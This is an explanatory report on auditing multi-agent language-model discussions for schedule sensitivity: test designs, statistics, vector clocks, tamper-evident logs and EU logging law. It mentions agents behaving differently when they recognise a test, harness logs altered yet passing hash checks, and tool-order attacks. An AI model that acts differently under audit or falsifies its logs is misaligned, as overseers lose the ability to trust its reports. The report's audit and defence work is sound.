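Failed runs need their own category. In Bounite and Iklassov's tests, the benchmark reported a 0% attack success rate when the model server had rejected every request. If one schedule produces longer transcripts and so more failures, counting each failure as a rejection would make software errors look like an effect of the schedule.

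### Reordering messages or regenerating the discussion

An auditor can keep the finished messages, shuffle them, and ask only the final reader to decide again. This measures the effect of reading order and takes one model call per order. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) did this with a model trained to choose between several agents' lines of reasoning. Shuffling the lines of reasoning raised accuracy from 34.83% to 35.17% on one set of questions and lowered it by less than one point on another. Some individual decisions changed, mostly on questions where several lines of reasoning were similar.

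To measure the effect of speaking order, the auditor has to regenerate the discussion, which lets more things vary. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) notes that in a plain rerun, the earlier agents write different reports, which could themselves change the outcome. It therefore freezes everything up to the step under test and continues from there in three versions: the original, one with the change, and one with the change undone.

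*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) uses a similar method for social-deduction games between language models. It saves each game at the start of every day, then replays the day with one player's language altered. Two unaltered replays measure ordinary variation, and all versions share the stored model replies until the altered player first speaks.

Freezing what came before works well for testing a change in round 3, such as removing a barrier. It doesn't help much in testing who should open the discussion, because almost nothing comes before the opening.

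### Which orders to test

Few auditors can test every possible order, but a small set of *rotations* puts each agent in each position once. For four agents, these are 1234, 2341, 3412 and 4123. However, agent 2 speaks immediately after agent 1 in three of those orders, and the reverse never happens. If agent 2 tends to repeat whatever it has just read, the rotations favour agent 1.

A *Williams design*, named after the statistician E. J. Williams, also balances who follows whom. For four agents it is:

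| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Order 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Order 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Order 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

For an even number $n$ of agents, the design has $n$ orders, in which each agent appears once in every position and immediately follows every other agent exactly once. The top row alternates between low and high numbers: 1, 2, $n$, 3, $n-1$ and so on. Each later row adds 1 to every entry in the row above, with $n$ going back to 1. For odd $n$, the design needs $n$ rows built the same way plus the reverse of each, which makes $2n$ orders. Five agents therefore need 10 of the 120 possible orders, but three agents need all six.

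The design balances only immediate neighbours, so it might miss an effect that appears only when, say, agents 1 and 3 have both spoken before agent 4.

Speaking order is easy to balance when there are only two speakers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) generated each of 100 debates with the arguments in both orders. This evens out any advantage of position in the average result. To measure that advantage, an auditor would also have to compare the two versions of each debate.

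Some orders make no sense to test. For example, a reviewer can't comment on a draft before the writer has produced it. Shuffling also makes no sense when the question itself refers to the order. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) shuffled sets of images in *Same Evidence, Different Answer* and had to drop 52 of the 70 questions in one collection because the wording referred to an image's position.

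### From flips to evidence

In the loan example, 30 of the 42 changed decisions went from reject to accept and 12 went the other way, so approvals rose by 18, or 9 percentage points. If the order had no effect on approvals, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction. McNemar's test checks this:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(30-12)^2}{30+12}\approx 7.7,$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005. (The exact version, which treats the 42 changes as coin tosses, gives 0.008.) The other 158 applications don't enter the calculation.

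Bounite and Iklassov report a much more lopsided case. Sorting the tool list alphabetically instead of in reverse raised the number of successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 118 to 193 out of 400. Of the 93 verdicts that changed, 84 changed to success and 9 to failure, for a test statistic of about 60. The number rose because alphabetical sorting put the attackers' tools at the top of the list. Their names began with capital letters, which computers sort before lower-case ones.

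McNemar's test detects only a net shift. If 21 applications had flipped each way, the statistic would be zero, even though 42 applicants would have received a different decision. In practice, Gemma 3 27B changed 7% of its verdicts between two start-up numbers while its attack success rate stayed at 8.2%. An auditor therefore needs to report both the sensitivity and the net shift.

The test also assumes that cases are independent. The 400 security cases came from only ten scenarios, and an order may affect all the cases from one scenario in the same way. Sorting significantly raised the success rate for three of seven models when Bounite and Iklassov counted cases, but for only two when they counted scenarios.

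For a single important case, suppose an auditor tries 60 random orders and the outcome never changes. If a share $u$ of all orders would change it, the chance of seeing no change is $(1-u)^{60}$. This falls to 5% at $u\approx 0.049$, so the 95% upper bound on $u$ is about 5%. For $n$ unchanged runs, the bound is approximately $3/n$. This limits the risk from an order drawn at random, but with ten agents, 5% of the possible orders is about 180,000, and an attacker who searches for an order that changes the outcome could still find one.

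### Sensitive, unanimous and harmful

Agreement within a run doesn't show that another run would reach the same answer. The two copying agents always agree when they take turns, but which one goes first determines the answer, so their schedule sensitivity is 100%. In the credit experiment by Bajaj and colleagues, the larger models were also nearly unanimous, yet speaking order had a strong effect.

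Sensitivity to the schedule isn't always harmful. For sensors that average in pairs, the order changes only how long agreement takes. In the debates run by Zhang and colleagues, a fixed order was about as accurate as a random one but made the agents' answers more alike.

When the right answers are known, an auditor can sort the flips into mistakes corrected and mistakes introduced. If the 42 loan decisions split evenly, accuracy stays the same, but 21 applicants are served better and 21 worse. In Xu and colleagues' debates, letting the stronger model speak first produced an average gain of 2.3 points, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points across 40 combinations of models and question sets, so that order probably did worse for some combinations. A designer can't assume that a published average applies to their own group.

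When the correct decisions aren't known, the auditor can still check who benefits from the speaking order. In Bajaj and colleagues' groups of small Llama 3.2 3B models, loan approval rates were high when the consumer advocate or data scientist spoke first and lower when the risk manager or regulator did. Having the advocate or data scientist speak first therefore helped applicants, whether or not they should have got the loan.

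### What published audits have found

Paruchuri and colleagues come closest to measuring schedule sensitivity as defined here, though they tested models individually and varied reading order. They tested 18 models that accept both text and images, presenting each question's answer options, documents or images in up to six orders. Order affected every model. On average, answers changed for 13% of questions with the best model, Gemini-Pro 3.1, and for 62% with the worst, a very small Qwen model. For some Gemini tests, they also ran the original order six times.

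| Model and material | Answers changed, different orders | Answers changed, same order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro 3.1, medical images | 10% | 3% | 7 points |
| Gemini-Flash 3, medical images | 14% | 10% | 4 points |
| Gemini-Pro 3.1, medical texts | 20% | 11% | 9 points |
| Gemini-Flash 3, medical texts | 21% | 15% | 6 points |

In three of the four rows, about half or more of the changes would have appeared without any reordering. The headline figures for the other models have no such control, so they overstate the effect of order by an unknown amount.

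Ordinary variation was much smaller in Bounite and Iklassov's test of models that judge whether to allow, block or escalate an agent's proposed action. Six of these judges gave different decisions in 7% to 47% of comparisons when they saw the same evidence in two random orders, but in at most 2.8% when the two presentations were identical. Whenever one of the most stable judges split its decisions on a proposal, it allowed the action in one order and blocked it in another. A seventh judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed its decision on 7 of 98 proposals.

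There is less evidence for whole groups. In the appendix to Bajaj and colleagues' paper, the 3B model's approval rates range from 36.4% to 95.4% across the 24 speaking orders (the low end is 67% in the main text). Chance can't explain a range that wide. But they report no reruns of the same order, so the range gives only a minimum for how many individual decisions depended on the order.

### When a faithful rerun is impossible

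The model may no longer exist, because companies retire hosted models and can update them without changing the name. For this reason, Paruchuri and colleagues state the dates of their tests, 4 to 25 May 2026. A substitute model is a poor guide, since the same delay pushed GPT and Gemini in opposite directions in Vashagh's experiment. Keeping a copy of an open model only partly solves the problem, because Bounite and Iklassov found that two servers with identical settings could differ on up to 116 of 397 verdicts.

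The audit can also require many model calls. With four agents and four rounds, each discussion takes 16 calls. Running 200 applications twice under each of the four Williams orders takes 25,600 calls, plus 800 for one independent baseline. Reordering the finished messages for a single final judge takes 1,600. An auditor with a small budget could concentrate on applications where the baseline answers disagree, which seem more likely to flip, as long as the final estimate weights the other applications properly.

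A tool such as a search or a credit check may return a different answer in a rerun. The auditor can replay the stored answers, but only until an agent in the new order makes a request that no agent made in the original run. More reruns don't solve this. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which replays the work of software-writing agents, notes that averaging can't generally remove a systematic shift. If an applicant's credit score has fallen since the original decision, for example, every new run that checks it will get the lower score. The auditor should therefore compare new runs in one order with new runs in the other, not with the old record.

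Agents may also behave differently if they can tell they are being tested. A model that is more careful in an audit might depend less on the order than it does in normal use. A test is harder to recognise if it uses real past applications in their original format rather than invented ones.

An auditor can avoid most of these problems by randomizing the speaking order for each new application during normal operation. This tests the current model with live tools under real conditions, and needs no extra discussions. However, it is less precise. If the group approves about half of applications, detecting a 9-point difference as reliably as in the 200 paired cases would take nearly 1,000 new applications. The auditor also can't detect flips that cancel out, because each application is discussed in only one order.

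## How can a group prove which order it used?

Randomizing the speaking order during normal operation gives an auditor good evidence only if the operator drew each order at random and ran each discussion only once. The auditor can't check either condition from a transcript, which lists the messages from top to bottom whether the agents took turns, answered simultaneously or received some messages late. The auditor needs a record of the schedule itself.

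### What the record must contain

For a group of models that discusses loan applications, an outsider would need at least the following.

| Entry | What it lets the outsider check |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted, with which model version and settings | Who spoke, and whether a later rerun uses the same agents |
| The exact text each agent received before it answered | Which messages it saw, and in what reading order |
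| When each message left its sender and when it reached each reader | Whether a message was late or missing |
| How the program chose the next speaker | Whether the program followed its own rule |
| Why the discussion stopped | Whether someone ended it at a convenient moment |

The second entry is easy to get wrong because programs often shorten a long discussion before passing it on, so a message can reach the program but not the agent. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes logging the source and hash of every piece of text an agent is shown, and recording what was kept or dropped each time text is shortened. It cites measurements of a similar log, which took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. With four agents, four rounds and two events per call, that comes to 16 kilobytes per discussion. The operator also has to save the full text of each prompt, which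 the hash can verify but not recreate.

If a fixed rule picks the next speaker, anyone can recompute the choice. If a language model picks the speaker, the record must also include that model's prompt and reply.

### Why timestamps are not enough

Suppose agent 2 replies to agent 1 one second after agent 1 writes, but agent 2's clock runs two seconds slow. The timestamps then put the reply before the message it answers. Even with perfect clocks, timestamps wouldn't show which messages a model had seen when it wrote its answer. A model that finishes its answer at 12:00:30 may have received its prompt at 12:00:00, in which case it never saw a message that arrived in between.

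A central program that logs messages as they arrive can record them in a different order from the one in which they were sent. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) gives an example in which one process sends a request to a central scheduler and then a message to a second process. The second process reads the message and sends its own request, which may reach the scheduler before the first request does.

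Lamport therefore defined order without clocks. Event $a$ *happened before* event $b$, written $a \to b$, in three cases:

- The same agent did both, $a$ first.
- $a$ is the sending of a message and $b$ is its receipt.
- A chain of such steps leads from $a$ to $b$.

If neither event happened before the other, they are *concurrent*, and neither can have influenced the other. One may still have an earlier clock reading.

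In Lamport's scheme, each agent keeps a counter and raises it between events. When an agent receives a message, it moves its counter past the number that came with the message. If $a \to b$, then $a$ has the lower number. But a lower number doesn't prove that $a \to b$, since concurrent events can have different numbers too.

*Vector clocks*, a later extension, remove this ambiguity by keeping one count per agent. When an agent writes a message, it raises its own count by one. When it reads a message, it compares its counts with the message's counts and keeps the higher one for each agent. In this example, agents 2 and 3 both reply to agent 1 without seeing each other's replies.

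| Message | Written by | Writer had read | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m_1$ | Agent 1 | Nothing | (1, 0, 0) |
| $m_2$ | Agent 2 | $m_1$ | (1, 1, 0) |
| $m_3$ | Agent 3 | $m_1$ | (1, 0, 1) |

One message happened before another exactly when their vectors differ and the first message's vector is no higher in any position. So $m_1$ came before both replies. The replies, $m_2$ and $m_3$, are concurrent because $m_2$'s vector is higher in the second position and $m_3$'s is higher in the third.

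A transcript that lists $m_1$, $m_2$, $m_3$ looks like a sequential debate, but in a sequential debate agent 3 would also have read $m_2$, and its vector would be (1, 1, 1). In a synchronous first round, the vectors would be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A reader can therefore identify the schedule from the vectors, provided the vectors count the messages that went into each agent's prompt, not just those that reached the program.

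Vector clocks don't show reading order, because an agent that reads $m_2$ before $m_3$ ends up with the same vector as one that reads $m_3$ first. They also miss anything agents learn outside the logged messages, such as from a shared file.

### Making a log hard to rewrite

An operator could edit the vectors afterwards, along with everything else. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007), in *PeerReview*, describe a system that makes such edits detectable when the computers in a network belong to different owners. Each computer keeps a log in which entry $k$ has a sequence number $s_k$, a type $t_k$ (such as "sent" or "received") and content $c_k$. It also has a hash that depends on the previous entry's hash:

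$$h_k = H\big(h_{k-1} \,\|\, s_k \,\|\, t_k \,\|\, H(c_k)\big),$$

where $\|$ means joining the pieces end to end. Changing, removing or moving an entry changes every later hash.

The log's owner could still recompute the whole chain, so someone else has to hold a copy of a hash. In PeerReview, a computer logs each message before sending it and attaches a signed copy of its latest hash. The receiver logs the message and returns its own signed hash. Each holds proof of what the other's log contained at that point. If either later produces a log whose chain doesn't include the hash it signed, anyone can see that it tampered with the log.

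A dishonest computer could keep two logs and show each partner a different one. A scheduler, for example, might tell agent 2 that agent 2 spoke first and tell agent 3 that agent 3 did. To catch this, the partners forward the signed hashes they receive to a set of *witnesses*. The witnesses then ask the computer for the log entries linking those hashes, which it can provide only if they all come from a single unbranched log.

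Witnesses also replay each log by running a clean copy of the computer's software on the logged inputs and comparing its outputs with those in the log. This requires deterministic software, which rules out most language models. An auditor could still replay the program that calls the models, using the models' stored replies and any stored random draws as inputs, to check whether it picked the speakers and assembled the prompts as it was supposed to.

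These methods can miss some ordering attacks. When a computer fails to acknowledge a message, the method from Haeberlen and colleagues can only mark it as suspect, because a slow network would look the same. A deliberate delay of 136 milliseconds, like the one in Vashagh's experiment, could pass for ordinary network variation. The method also requires that each computer or at least one of its witnesses be honest. A company that runs every agent, the scheduler and the witnesses holds all the signing keys, so it can produce matching receipts for a discussion that never took place.

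### What a consistent log can hide

A hash chain proves that nobody has changed an entry since the last hash that an outsider holds, but not that the entry was true when the program wrote it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a coding agent's *harness*, the program that calls the model, runs its tools and writes the log. They made the harness leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The harness's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

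Logs can also be incomplete without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither it nor the rejection. The logs of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5 were missing tool calls for this or a similar reason.

Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of 16 coding-agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, and the other 13 did not. A language model made these judgements and had to cite lines of code for each one. A model from a second company also found no framework that met the standard.

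Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. When the researchers altered one item in each log, the examiners that best told altered logs from clean ones noticed only about half of the alterations. Comparing each log with a second one, written by separate software, worked much better. The second log recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, every process started and every file changed. Comparing the two logs in both directions caught 64 of 66 alterations in the GPT-5.5 runs and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered logs. The researchers had fixed the comparison rules before these runs.

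The model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in these runs matched the second log exactly. Such copies could be very useful for checking a debate, because each includes the full prompt, which shows what the agent read and in what order. However, the experiments covered only single agents on coding tasks, and nobody has yet tested how well this works for groups.

An operator can also deceive with an accurate log, for example by running a loan discussion ten times and handing over only the log of the run it liked best. The provider's copies would reveal the other nine runs, unless the operator used a different account for them. The logging system in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lets outsiders verify the order of events, but its designers explicitly don't promise that every event reaches the log.

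Publishing the latest hash somewhere the operator doesn't control, such as a public timestamping service, prevents later rewriting of the log. This is worthwhile because outsiders must still trust an operator that runs its own append-only log, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out. To expose discarded runs as well, the operator would have to register each case publicly before its discussion starts.

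### Proving that an order was random

With five agents, a favoured agent comes first in 20% of fair draws. If the operator can secretly draw up to ten times and stop when it likes the result, the favoured agent comes first with probability

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%.$$

The final order looks as random as any other.

One defence against redraws is for the operator to commit to the speaking orders in advance. The operator picks a random number, called a *seed*, publishes its hash before the discussions, and reveals the seed afterwards. A published formula turns the seed and each case number into a speaking order, so anyone can recompute the orders. The operator can't change the seed after publishing the hash, but it can try many seeds beforehand. About one seed in 3,000 would put the favoured agent first in at least 35 of 100 discussions, and a computer could find one almost instantly.

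A *public randomness beacon* closes this loophole. It is a service that publishes a new random number at fixed times, which nobody can predict or choose. The operator announces beforehand that it will use, say, the first number published after an application closes. If $b$ is that number and $i$ is the case number, the order could be number

$$H(b, i) \bmod 120$$

in a published list of the 120 possible orders. Nobody knows the order until the application is final, so nobody can time or reword an application to suit it.

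A *verifiable random function* keeps the order secret for longer. The operator holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For any input, the secret key produces one random-looking output and a proof. Anyone with the public key can use the proof to check that the output is the only valid one for that input, so the operator can't redraw. The operator has to publish the public key before it knows the inputs, or it could try many keys, just as it could try many seeds. Using the beacon's number as the input prevents this, and outsiders still can't work out the order until the operator reveals it.

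With any of these methods, an operator that can decide after the draw which model counts as "agent 1" can choose who goes first. If it can report a crash and draw again, it gets another chance at the order it wants. The operator should therefore number the agents and cases in advance, keep the same order after a crash, and account for every case number, including those of abandoned discussions. Even then, the proof covers only the draw, so the operator still needs the log to show that the agents spoke in that order.

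### Checking past orders

If the operator didn't use any of these methods, an auditor can still look for signs of bias in old logs. In 100 fair draws among five agents, each agent should come first about 20 times, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} = 4.$$

An agent that came first 35 times is $(35-20)/4 = 3.75$ standard deviations above the expected 20. The chance of a count that high or higher is about 1 in 3,000 for an agent the auditor suspected beforehand. If the auditor instead picked the agent that came first most often, the chance is about 1 in 600, because any of the five agents could have had the high count.

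Occasional cheating is harder to detect. If the operator puts its favourite first in one discussion in ten and draws fairly in the rest, the favourite would be expected to go first in 28 of 100 discussions, only two standard deviations above the 20 expected from fair draws. Over 1,000 discussions, the expected count would be 280, more than six standard deviations above the 200 expected from fair draws.

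An operator that wants approvals could start each discussion with an agent that already leans towards approval. In a group of five, each agent might still speak first about 20% of the time, so counting first turns might not reveal the bias. To detect it, the auditor can compare the first speakers' independent baseline answers with those of the whole group. If 50% of all baseline answers are approvals but 70% of the first speakers' are, someone has probably been choosing the order.

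### Building the order into the program

Software can also enforce an order from the start. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents ZipperGen, in which a developer writes one description of the whole exchange and the system derives a separate program for each agent. In one example, a reviewer and an executor work in parallel and both report to an orchestrator. The orchestrator's program always reads the review before the result, so if the executor finishes first, the orchestrator waits for the review.

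In another example, two models decide whether a patient has a given diagnosis. Each assesses the notes alone, then both exchange verdicts and reconsider until they agree or reach a limit. An auditor can see from the description that the first assessments are independent and the later rounds synchronous. Bollig and colleagues give computer-checked proofs that every completed run follows the description and that the agents can't deadlock. The proofs don't cover a model call that never returns. To the researchers' knowledge, the popular frameworks LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI offer no such guarantees.

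Khan shows that LangGraph's component for running tools can also let the tools' effects happen out of order, even when the model's output is unmodified. Adding a step that commits the effects in a fixed order removes the problem.

A guaranteed order can still be a bad one. When Bollig and colleagues asked models to write such descriptions for simple arithmetic, all ten that GPT-4.1 wrote passed the system's checks on the first attempt, but only six produced the right answer. An outsider also needs evidence that the operator ran the published program. ZipperGen stores every message and decision, but it writes that record itself, so the record alone isn't enough.

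### What the law requires

In the European Union, the main rule on such logs is the European Commission's *Article 12*, part of the AI Act. It requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and helping the organisations that use it monitor its operation.

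The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. According to a summary of *Article 12*, those logs must include when someone used the system, which database it searched, which data matched and who verified the results. The guide *Record keeping* notes that the Act doesn't specify what data other systems must record.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, amended the Act to postpone them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, including personal credit, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated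 products.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention the order in which agents act or read messages. A lender could log every input, output and timestamp without recording what each model had read before it answered. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people work with AI, such system-level logs are insufficient for compliance, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight rather than a single bad output.

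The article can reasonably be read as already covering order in some systems. If tests show that the speaking order often decides who gets a loan, the order is relevant to identifying a risk, and the logs should include it. But regulators don't have to read the article that way, and a technical standard could state the requirement more clearly. The closest candidate so far is a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft defines a hash-chained log format for AI agents. A hash chain fixes the order of the entries in a log, which is not the same as recording the order in which each agent read its messages.
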